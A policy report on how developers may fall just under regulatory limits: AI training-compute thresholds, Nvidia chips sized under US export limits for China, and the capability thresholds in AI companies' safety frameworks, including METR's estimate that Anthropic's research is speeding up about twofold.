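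If algorithms are the main explanation, the thresholds are outdated and nobody has gamed them. McCandlish expects the problem to get worse as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, because capabilities could then improve faster without much larger training runs. He concludes that regulators should also consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research. Participants in the LessWrong discussion also saw a problem for proposed international agreements that would slow AI development by monitoring large clusters of chips. If frontier models need less compute than the planners assumed, a secret project could use a smaller cluster, which is easier to hide.

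### Accounting choices

Some models could be under a threshold by one counting method and over it by another. One difference is whether the method includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, though this usually adds little. If a developer used a model with 450 billion active parameters to generate ten trillion private tokens, including that compute would add 9 × 10^24 operations. That would put a total of 9.5 × 10^25 over California's threshold but leave a total of 5 × 10^25 under it.

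Distillation can make a much bigger difference. Suppose a developer spends 3 × 10^26 FLOP on a large parent model and 5 × 10^25 on a smaller one that learns from it. The smaller model may get much of its ability from the parent, but under the Commission's guidelines its total is only 5 × 10^25. Nesov suspects that one of Anthropic's Opus models learned partly from the larger Mythos. If so, the counting rules, rather than better algorithms, explain part of why that model is so capable for its compute.

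*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) identifies four practices that can preserve or raise a model's capabilities while reducing the training compute that the law counts: fine-tuning, reusing existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute at inference, when the model answers questions. Developers adopted all four for ordinary commercial reasons, so their use is not evidence of gaming. The table shows what a legal definition can leave out in each case and how lawmakers could close the gap.

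| Practice | What a narrow definition leaves out | Legal fix |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Abilities that a model gains after its first stage of training | Count all later training towards one running total |
| Reuse of models | Compute that went into an earlier model whose abilities pass to the new one | Count the earlier model's compute, or a share of it |
| Expansion | The training of a smaller model that a developer enlarges instead of starting afresh | Treat both as one model and add their totals |
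| Inference | Better results from longer reasoning or repeated attempts | Test the model as people will actually use it, and let regulators act on the results |

The EU, California and New York have already adopted the first fix, and the EU's rule on merged models partly covers reuse. Counting the compute of every parent model would go further, but this would be hard to apply when the parent belongs to another company that keeps that figure secret. It would also cover many small, weak models only because a large one was used to train them.

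### Deliberate sizing

There is no publicly documented case of a developer cutting back a training run to stay under a compute threshold. Anthropic's disclosure is not such a case. McCandlish attributes the low totals to efficiency, and since June 2026 the company has been asking lawmakers to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently, although it doesn't know their figures. A company that had arranged its training to stay under 10^26 would have little reason to disclose that it was under, and then ask for a threshold that would cover it.

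The notch model also suggests that developers should rarely have sized models to stay below the thresholds so far. In California, the reporting duties of smaller developers cost little compared with the training run. A larger developer also needs a safety framework, but once it has trained one model above the threshold, keeping the next one below avoids only the duties that apply to that next model.

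The EU's duties are heavier, but a leading developer still gains little from stopping at 10^25 if it needs several times as much compute to compete, and the Commission could designate its model anyway. The incentive to stay below the threshold is strongest for a second-tier company whose best model would otherwise use slightly more than 10^25. This incentive is growing everywhere, because better algorithms reduce the capability a developer gives up by using less compute, and stricter laws, such as the annual audits Illinois will require from 2028, add to the burden of crossing a threshold.

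### Looking for bunching

In principle, researchers could check whether developers deliberately size models to stay below a threshold without knowing anyone's motives. They could run a bunching test on Epoch AI's public estimates, which would look for an unusual number of models just below the threshold. In April 2025, Epoch knew of only two models above 10^26, so there was almost no data for such a test at that threshold.

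A shortage of models trained with just over 10^26 operations would also be hard to interpret. French firms come in every size, so a shortage of firms with 50 to 58 employees stands out, but AI models become scarce near the size of the largest training runs whether or not a law sets a threshold there. In early 2025, a lack of models just above 10^26 could simply have meant that few developers had built clusters large enough to train one.

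There are more models near 10^25 FLOP, but estimates of their training compute are too rough to show whether developers are deliberately staying just under the threshold. Suppose training 40 models took between 3.2 × 10^24 and 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP each, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About four of them should fall between 8 × 10^24 and the threshold. If five more developers each reduced a training run to land in that range, it would hold nine models. Researchers who knew every total exactly would notice the excess, because chance alone would put nine or more models there less than 2 percent of the time.

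Outsiders do not know the compute totals and can only estimate them. If their estimates are within a factor of three of the truth nine times out of ten, an estimate for a model inside the band would fall inside it only about 13 percent of the time. The five extra models would then add less than one, on average, to the count in the band, which is too small an effect to distinguish from ordinary variation.

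Errors of this size are realistic. Nesov had estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to pretrain, working from evidence such as the prices that Anthropic charges. After McCandlish's statement, he revised his assumptions:

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
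| Total tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

The two estimates differ by a factor of four and fall on opposite sides of California's threshold. Compute is hard to estimate partly because it depends on the numerical precision used in training. Older chips can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so someone who knows exactly how many chips a developer used, and for how long, but not the precision, could still be wrong by a factor of two.

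A better test would use a change in the law, as Ito and Sallee did when Japan's weight thresholds changed and the spikes in car weights moved to the new ones. For most of 2025, no American threshold of 10^26 was in force. If developers had been keeping models below 10^26 to avoid regulation, more models should have passed it that year. But training runs were growing quickly anyway, so an increase would be weak evidence of avoidance.

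Public estimates therefore show no sign that developers are bunching below the thresholds, but they would not be expected to reveal it if only a handful were. The European Commission can get better data. Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP must report their compute totals to it, and developers of smaller general-purpose models must keep training records that it can generally request. It could use these figures to compare models on either side of its threshold. It could also ask a developer just below the threshold for its original training plan, which would be better evidence of intent than any distribution of compute totals.

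### The dispute over 10^25

When Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025, it described the 10^26 compute threshold as a starting point. It argues for 10^25 on the grounds that 10^26 no longer identifies the most capable models. A 10^25 threshold would match the EU's and cover more Claude models, which McCandlish considers reasonable. A federal bill with the 10^25 threshold was circulating in Congress by October 2026.

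David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the bill. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he attributed it to Anthropic and wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he added two objections in late November: leading models are at roughly 10^27 FLOP, about a hundred times the proposed 10^25 threshold, and compliance costs would favor better-funded labs over smaller ones.

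Sacks and McCandlish disagree partly about where the frontier is. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP looks minor if leading models take 10^27, but it is within a factor of ten of the frontier if some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier took less than 10^26. Both could be right about different models, since Nesov expects Anthropic's next large model to take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, and the leading companies sell smaller models alongside their largest. A threshold aimed only at the biggest runs would miss the efficient models that McCandlish described.

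Sacks is right that start-ups can afford to cross the lower threshold. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 percent of its peak speed would need about 7 million hours to perform 10^25 operations. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the final training run would cost about $14 million, compared with $140 million for 10^26 operations. In Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, the lower threshold would cover about twice as many models as the higher one by the end of 2028.

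Whether those start-ups would face heavy duties depends on the rest of the law. Anthropic's recommendation concerns large developers. If the federal law had a revenue test like California's, a company with $50 million in sales could train a model at 2 × 10^25 and avoid the costliest requirements. Without such a test, Sacks's objection is much stronger. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its response to the Hugging Face hack, which suggests how expensive safeguards can be. Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed about OpenAI's proposals for California, made a similar point to Sacks's, that large companies may be able to absorb such costs when their competitors cannot.

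European companies raised the same concern before the EU adopted its threshold. In November 2023, the news site Euractiv reported that France, Germany and Italy were resisting binding rules for the most powerful models, and that two start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied their governments against them. They opposed the duties as a whole rather than a particular number. The following month, EU negotiators reached a compromise that kept the duties but used 10^25 to limit who would bear them. More recently, EU governments and others have urged the Commission to update that figure.

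Better algorithms would also erode the new threshold. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, lowering the threshold tenfold would offset about two and a half years of progress, or less if AI speeds up the research as McCandlish expects. By then, a developer could use 10^25 FLOP to train a model as capable as one that now takes 10^26. Lowering the threshold again would cover still cheaper models and more of the small companies that Sacks wants to protect.

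## AI chips designed to fall just under export limits

US export rules set numeric limits on the specifications of AI chips. Since 2022 Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, has repeatedly made chips for China that fall just below the current limits, and the US government has kept changing the limits. Chipmakers publish their chips' specifications, so anyone can compare a chip with the limits in force when it came out, whereas outsiders can only guess how much compute went into most AI models.

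### The 600 GB/s limit

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set the first limit in October 2022, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau wanted to keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons design, military planning and surveillance. Exporters needed a licence to send a chip to China if it both had a processing score of 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. The bureau said it would review most applications with a presumption of denial, so the licence requirement was close to a ban.

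Developers split the training of a large model across thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results. If the links between the chips are slow, the processors spend time idle.

Nvidia's A100 had a score of 4,992 and a link speed of 600 GB/s. The rule covered only chips that met both thresholds, so Nvidia could avoid it by lowering either number. It lowered the link speed and left the processing speed unchanged. Lee (2022), in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, reported that Chinese sellers were advertising the new version, the A800, with a link speed of 400 GB/s. Nvidia had known since August that the government was restricting the A100, and it said that the A800 had gone into production in the third quarter, so the replacement was ready at almost the same time as the rule.

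Nvidia did the same with its next chip, the H100, whose Chinese version was called the H800. According to the hardware site TechPowerUp, the H800 model that fits a standard server slot had 300 GB/s links instead of 600 GB/s. Complying by slowing the processor would have weakened the chip much more. The fastest H100 scores about 15,800, so Nvidia would have had to cut its speed by 70 percent to get below 4,800.

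Nvidia's choice is what the notch model predicts. The company had warned that the restrictions put about $400 million of sales to China at risk in a single quarter (Fortune, 2023). The slower links were a drawback for customers, but a much smaller one than having no chip. Wayne Lam, an analyst interviewed by Lee, called the A800 a clear downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips together. A year later, however, the government concluded that chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". DeepSeek later demonstrated this in practice, reporting that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. It reduced the effect of the slow links by having the chips exchange data while they were still calculating.

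### Total processing performance and performance density

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced these limits in October 2023. It dropped the limit on link speed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around that limit. The new rule used a chip's total processing performance, its performance density, and whether the maker had designed or marketed it for data centres.

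Total processing performance, or TPP, is

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length).

Each such step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Chipmakers count that as two operations, so in practice TPP is the advertised number of trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each input. Multiplying by the bit length puts different precisions on one scale, since many chips can do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones. A chip that does 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits has a TPP of 4,800 either way. If the precisions give different results, the highest one counts. The calculation uses the highest speed that the maker claims in its manual or brochure, excluding inflated figures that assume the chip can skip zeros in the data.

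Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres, counting only circuits made with three-dimensional transistors. The bureau added it "to prevent technical workarounds", in particular buying more, smaller chips that together match a restricted one. For example, a chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 mm² has a density of 6.7 and needs a licence, although its TPP is less than half of 4,800.

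For data-centre chips going to China, the two measures combined as follows.

| TPP | Performance density | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with denial presumed |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence, with denial presumed |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notify the bureau before exporting |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notify the bureau before exporting |
| Anything lower | | Neither |

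A seller who notified the bureau had to wait up to 25 days while officials decided whether to allow the export. Chips for gaming and other uses outside data centres were exempt below a TPP of 4,800, whatever their density, and needed a notification at or above it.

### The H20 and the RTX 4090D

Nvidia's next data-centre chip for China was the H20, a version of the H100 with most of its processing capacity disabled. It can do 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives

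TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368.

The chip's area is about 814 mm², so its performance density is 2,368 / 814, or 2.9. Its TPP and density put it in the last row of the table. If Nvidia had made the H20 1.4 percent faster, its TPP would have reached 2,400. The density limit falls from 3.2 to 1.6 at that point, so every sale would have needed a notification.

The chip's large area also helped. The rule counts all of the logic area, including circuits the maker has switched off. On a chip smaller than 740 mm², the same processing speed would have given a density above 3.2. Extra silicon can therefore move a chip into a class with looser rules, much as extra weight did for Japanese cars.

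The RTX 4090 is a gaming card that also works well for AI. It does about 661 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of roughly 5,285. To make the RTX 4090D for China, Nvidia disabled 11 percent of the processing cores, which lowered the TPP to about 4,707, 2 percent below the limit. The card kept its 24 gigabytes (GB) of memory and its full memory speed. A data-centre chip with the same performance density, about 7.7, would have needed a licence, so the card avoided one only because it qualified for the gaming exemption and its TPP was below the limit. In 2025 Nvidia released another card for China just under the limit, the RTX 5090D, with a TPP of about 4,750, compared with about 6,700 for the standard 5090.

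### What Nvidia removed from the H20 and what it kept

The specifications of the fastest server version of each chip show how the cuts followed the rules.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 trillion | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H800 | 989 trillion | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
| H20 | 148 trillion | 96 GB | 4,000 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
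| H200 | 989 trillion | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s | 900 GB/s |

The H800 has full processing speed but slow links between chips. The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's processing speed and full-speed links, because the 2023 rule no longer limited link speed. It also has more and faster memory than the H100, since memory size and speed did not count towards total processing performance (TPP).

The H20 is much weaker than the H100 for training. In an earlier example, 16,000 H100s passed 10^25 operations in 18 days. The same number of H20s, at the same utilisation, would need about four months.

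A finished language model produces text one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, each taking up one byte. With a single user, memory speed limits the H20 to about 57 tokens per second (4,000 GB per second / 70 GB) and the H100 to about 48, so the H20 answers faster even though it has a seventh of the H100's processing speed.

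The H20's advantage disappears on a busy service, because the chip can read the parameters once for many users but must do more arithmetic for each one. In this simplified example, processing speed becomes the H20's bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous requests and the H100's at about 295. An operator with heavy traffic would get more total output from an H100. But the H20 remained a capable chip for running models, which developers also do a lot during training, when they generate synthetic data or have a model attempt tasks in reinforcement learning.

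### Memory bandwidth from April 2025

The Trump administration closed this gap in April 2025 with a letter rather than a published rule. Nvidia disclosed that the government required a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two.

Nvidia responded with the RTX 6000D, which is based on its newer Blackwell design and intended mainly for running models. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the chip had a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s, just under the new limit of 1,400 GB/s. The comparable product outside China has a bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s. The original RTX 5090D also had 1,792 GB/s, and Nvidia released a second version with 1,344 GB/s.

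In these cases Nvidia cut memory bandwidth, which had made the H20 useful. The RTX 6000D has about a third of the H20's bandwidth, so by the reasoning above it would produce text for a single user at about a third of the speed.

The US government soon reversed its position on the H20. In July 2025 Nvidia said that officials had assured it of licences, and in August the company agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. By then Chinese authorities were discouraging purchases of the H20, and in September they told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX 6000D.

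### The H200 and later chips

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. The bureau now reviews applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

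Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives the H200's 16-bit speed as 989.5 trillion operations per second, which makes its TPP 15,832, or 6.7 times that of the H20. The chip closest to the new limit is AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900. AMD did not design it to fit the limit, since it was already on sale when the bureau wrote the rule, and the bureau named it as an example of a chip that qualifies. This time officials apparently drew the limit around existing products, so the MI325X's position is not evidence of avoidance. Nvidia's Blackwell B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, is far above the limit, and the bureau still applies a presumption of denial to export license applications for it.

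Several conditions in this policy make it hard to design another chip like the A800 or the H20 for the Chinese market. A chip qualifies only if it was commercially available in the United States when the rule came out. For each product, the total processing performance that a company ships to China cannot exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers, which rules out chips sold only in China. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from every shipment, whereas the 2022 and 2023 rules relied on the maker's published specifications.

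Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, defended the new policy by saying that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that he pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

The limit mattered less than China's own policy. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the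 quarter to 25 October, but that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

A day earlier, the Commerce Department had imposed a rule on chips that Chinese companies rent. The 2023 rule already restricted sales to data centres abroad whose owners were based in China. According to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), the new rule takes effect 90 days after publication and also requires a licence for advanced chips going to other companies' data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese firms. Renting had made the earlier limits less important, because a company that can rent a Blackwell chip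 in Malaysia has little need to buy a slower one for use in China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, and quotes a lawyer who thinks some of this may have happened in data centres outside China.

### Evidence of intent

There is much better evidence of intent for chips than for training runs.

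| Chip | Specification | Value | Limit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Link speed | 400 GB/s | 600 GB/s | 33% |
| H20 | TPP | 2,368 | 2,400 | 1.3% |
| RTX 4090D | TPP | 4,707 | 4,800 | 1.9% |
| RTX 5090D | TPP | 4,750 | 4,800 | 1.0% |
| RTX 6000D | Memory bandwidth | 1,398 GB/s | 1,400 GB/s | 0.1% |

Chip specifications are public and fairly exact because customers need to know what they are buying. But public estimates of training compute are far too rough to reveal a margin of 1 or 2 percent.

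Nvidia also sold these chips for one market, alongside an unrestricted version for everyone else. The unrestricted version shows what Nvidia would have sold in that market without the export limits, whereas economists studying French firms have to estimate how large a company with 49 employees would have become without the law. The A100 and the A800 differ in link speed and little else, and a customer would have no reason to prefer slower links.

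Nvidia's designs also changed when the limits changed, as Japanese cars did when the weight classes changed. The company cut link speed while the government limited link speed. When the government limited TPP, Nvidia restored link speed and cut processing speed, and after the April 2025 letter it cut memory bandwidth. This is further evidence that Nvidia designed the chips around the limits, because engineering reasons or ordinary demand would not produce that sequence.

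Nvidia has been open about the purpose of these chips. It told Lee that the A800 met the government's "clear test for reduced export control" and that nobody could reprogram the chip to exceed the limit. That second claim closely follows the 2022 rule, which covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the restricted link speed. TechPowerUp reported that Nvidia, commenting on the H800, said its 800 series was "fully compliant with export control regulations".

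### Lawful compliance or evasion

Nvidia's defence is that it obeyed the limit the government published. A company is entitled to sell chips that fall under a licensing limit without asking permission. The bureau wrote that it did not want to interfere unduly with commercial trade. It exempted gaming chips below 4,800 and asked the public how to exempt more chips that posed no concern for training large AI systems. Lam described the A800 as "designed to avoid" the restrictions, but he also thought the redesign made "ample business sense".

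Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that Nvidia's sales to China served American interests. In April 2026 he said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News. This is an argument against strict limits in general, and it does not settle whether Nvidia's chips were consistent with the purpose of the limits that existed.

In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned chipmakers at a defence conference that if they redesigned a chip "around a particular cut line" and it still enabled China to do AI, she would control its export "the very next day". If she had followed through, staying under a published limit would not have protected a seller for long. But the government was slow in practice. It had taken about 11 months to restrict the A800 after Lee's report. Raimondo left office in January 2025 without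 restricting the H20, and her successors restricted it that April, after Nvidia had been selling it for about a year. Nvidia could therefore expect a redesigned chip to earn money for many months even if officials disliked it.

Nobody has shown that these designs broke the law. Whether they count as gaming depends on how much they reduced the harm, which differs between chips. The A800 and H800 are the clearest examples of gaming, because the bureau wanted to limit China's ability to train advanced models and these chips preserved most of that ability.

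To make the H20, Nvidia cut the H100's processing speed by about 85 percent, which made the chip much worse for training. But the bureau said in 2023 that it was concerned about the deployment of AI models as well as their development, and the H20 was in some respects better for deployment than the chip it replaced. TPP measured this ability poorly, and Nvidia took full advantage of that.

The RTX 6000D is the weakest example of gaming the limits, even though it falls under its limit by the smallest margin. Its memory bandwidth is far below the H20's, so if the government's aim in April 2025 was to deny China fast memory, the limit largely worked. The RTX 4090D is a stronger example, since losing 11 percent of its cores makes little difference to what a buyer can do with it. Whether that mattered depends on how many buyers put gaming cards into data centres, which can't be determined from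 the card's specifications.

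## Capability thresholds in developers' own safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set their own limits for dangerous abilities in their AI models and publish them in safety frameworks, whereas the US government set the limits that Nvidia designed its chips around. The three developers also run most of the tests on their own models and decide what the results mean.

### From a description to a safeguard

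Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains four capability thresholds, all written in words rather than numbers. One covers AI systems that could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Testing this directly would mean letting volunteers build a weapon, so developers use safer tasks as stand-ins.

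In 2025 Anthropic asked volunteers to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, while those who also had the company's new model, Claude Opus 4, scored 63 percent, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had estimated that the risk would be acceptable if the model improved scores by up to 2.8 times. The result was below this limit, but in the system card, the report published with the model, Anthropic judged it too close to rule out an unacceptable risk. As a precaution, the company applied stricter protections, including filters that block dangerous requests and better security against theft of the model's weights.

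OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability though it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold on its tests, which a model should reach some time before it has the dangerous capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, but the company concluded that it was still below the capability threshold.

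These tests are better at ruling out an ability than at proving it. A model that cannot write a sensible plan is unlikely to help much with a weapon, but one that writes a good plan may still be little use to an amateur in a laboratory. Once models do well on the stand-in task, the score no longer helps show whether they have the dangerous ability, and the developer has to rely on judgement.

Anthropic's current policy leaves more to judgement than earlier versions did. The company writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It thinks a developer should instead make a "strong argument" that its models are safe, and acknowledges that companies may disagree widely about what counts as one. The remaining numbers are mostly used to define terms. For example, the threshold for novel weapons concerns work that would require one of perhaps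 a few hundred leading specialists if no AI models better than those of 2023 were available.

### Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for models that automate AI research. The companies worry that such models could lead to every other dangerous ability much sooner. The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework.

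| Company | Threshold | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | As useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Fully automated AI research, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
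| Google DeepMind | AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, or full automation of any Google team that works on improving AI, at similar cost | Stronger security; a documented safety argument before deployment |
| Anthropic | A replacement for all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or a doubled pace of progress that is plausibly due to automation | Security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests, externally reviewed risk reports |

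OpenAI's "Critical" threshold requires progress to be five times as fast as in 2024, while Anthropic's requires the pace of progress to double. A model could therefore be above Anthropic's threshold and far below OpenAI's.

Anthropic defines double the rate of progress as making two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year. Its example starts with a year in which training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so that the "effective" scale of training grows

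3 × 3 = 9 times.

Two such years would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so a developer that achieved an 81-fold increase in one year would have doubled its rate of progress. If compute still tripled that year, algorithms would have to become 81 / 3 = 27 times as efficient, which is three years' worth of algorithmic progress.

Researchers would have to speed up by more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that

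rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

With the same compute, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. Cotra, who works at the evaluator METR, puts the likely range at four to nine times. She suggests the figure may now be about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. A company therefore can't infer that it has reached the threshold just because its researchers feel twice as productive.

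Under the policy's definition, the pace must also be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or compute, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic can treat the threshold as met if it observes or expects such a doubling.

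### Three filings and a system card

Anthropic's published assessments changed quickly in late 2026, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

| Date | Document | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | AI had sped up research significantly, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Prospectus | Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
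| 2 November | First amendment | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had missed an acceleration in the past |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the three versions of the prospectus and noticed that the last also dropped the statement that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The last two rows of the table are compatible, because the system card covers one model while the filing covers the company's expected progress.

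Letting expectations trigger the threshold makes sense because benchmark scores measure finished models. By the time a trend in the scores shows faster progress, the research behind it is months old, and a company that waited for the trend could adopt its safeguards a model generation late. But an outsider can't check an expectation against a test result, and Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

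It is also unclear what the determination changed. In the first amendment, Anthropic wrote that it had no plans to let Claude design and build later frontier models without substantial human oversight, and that it was considering a policy update to preserve human control (杨, 2026, *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*). In the second, it said it was still "evaluating the implications". Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

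### METR's measurement

The fullest outside evidence comes from METR. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work.

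The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. METR also learned when each internal model had become available to most of Anthropic's staff, which let it place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier rate, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). With only the public models, someone could still argue that scores had jumped once, with no lasting change in pace.

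The 95 percent confidence interval around 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty varies gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or that the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

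Considering all the evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

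Even if all of METR's central figures are right, Anthropic may not have crossed its threshold. If the pace is 2.0 times the old one and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, assuming the contributions add up. Anthropic's definition requires double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, which would be 2.4, so a pace of 2.0 would fall short. Measured against the historical rate alone, the same pace would meet the threshold exactly. METR's baseline period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, in which case a comparison with the company's fastest earlier period would be a harder test.

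Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

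The review also revealed a difference between two versions of the August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up below a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was also slightly below 2, but it added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The 1.97 figure is 1.5 percent below the threshold, a margin similar to those on Nvidia's chips. It isn't evidence of gaming here, because Nvidia could set a chip's speed precisely, while the uncertainty in Anthropic's figure is many times larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2. The public report was misleading because it presented the speed-up as below the threshold when it was about as likely to be above it.

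### What the public could not see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

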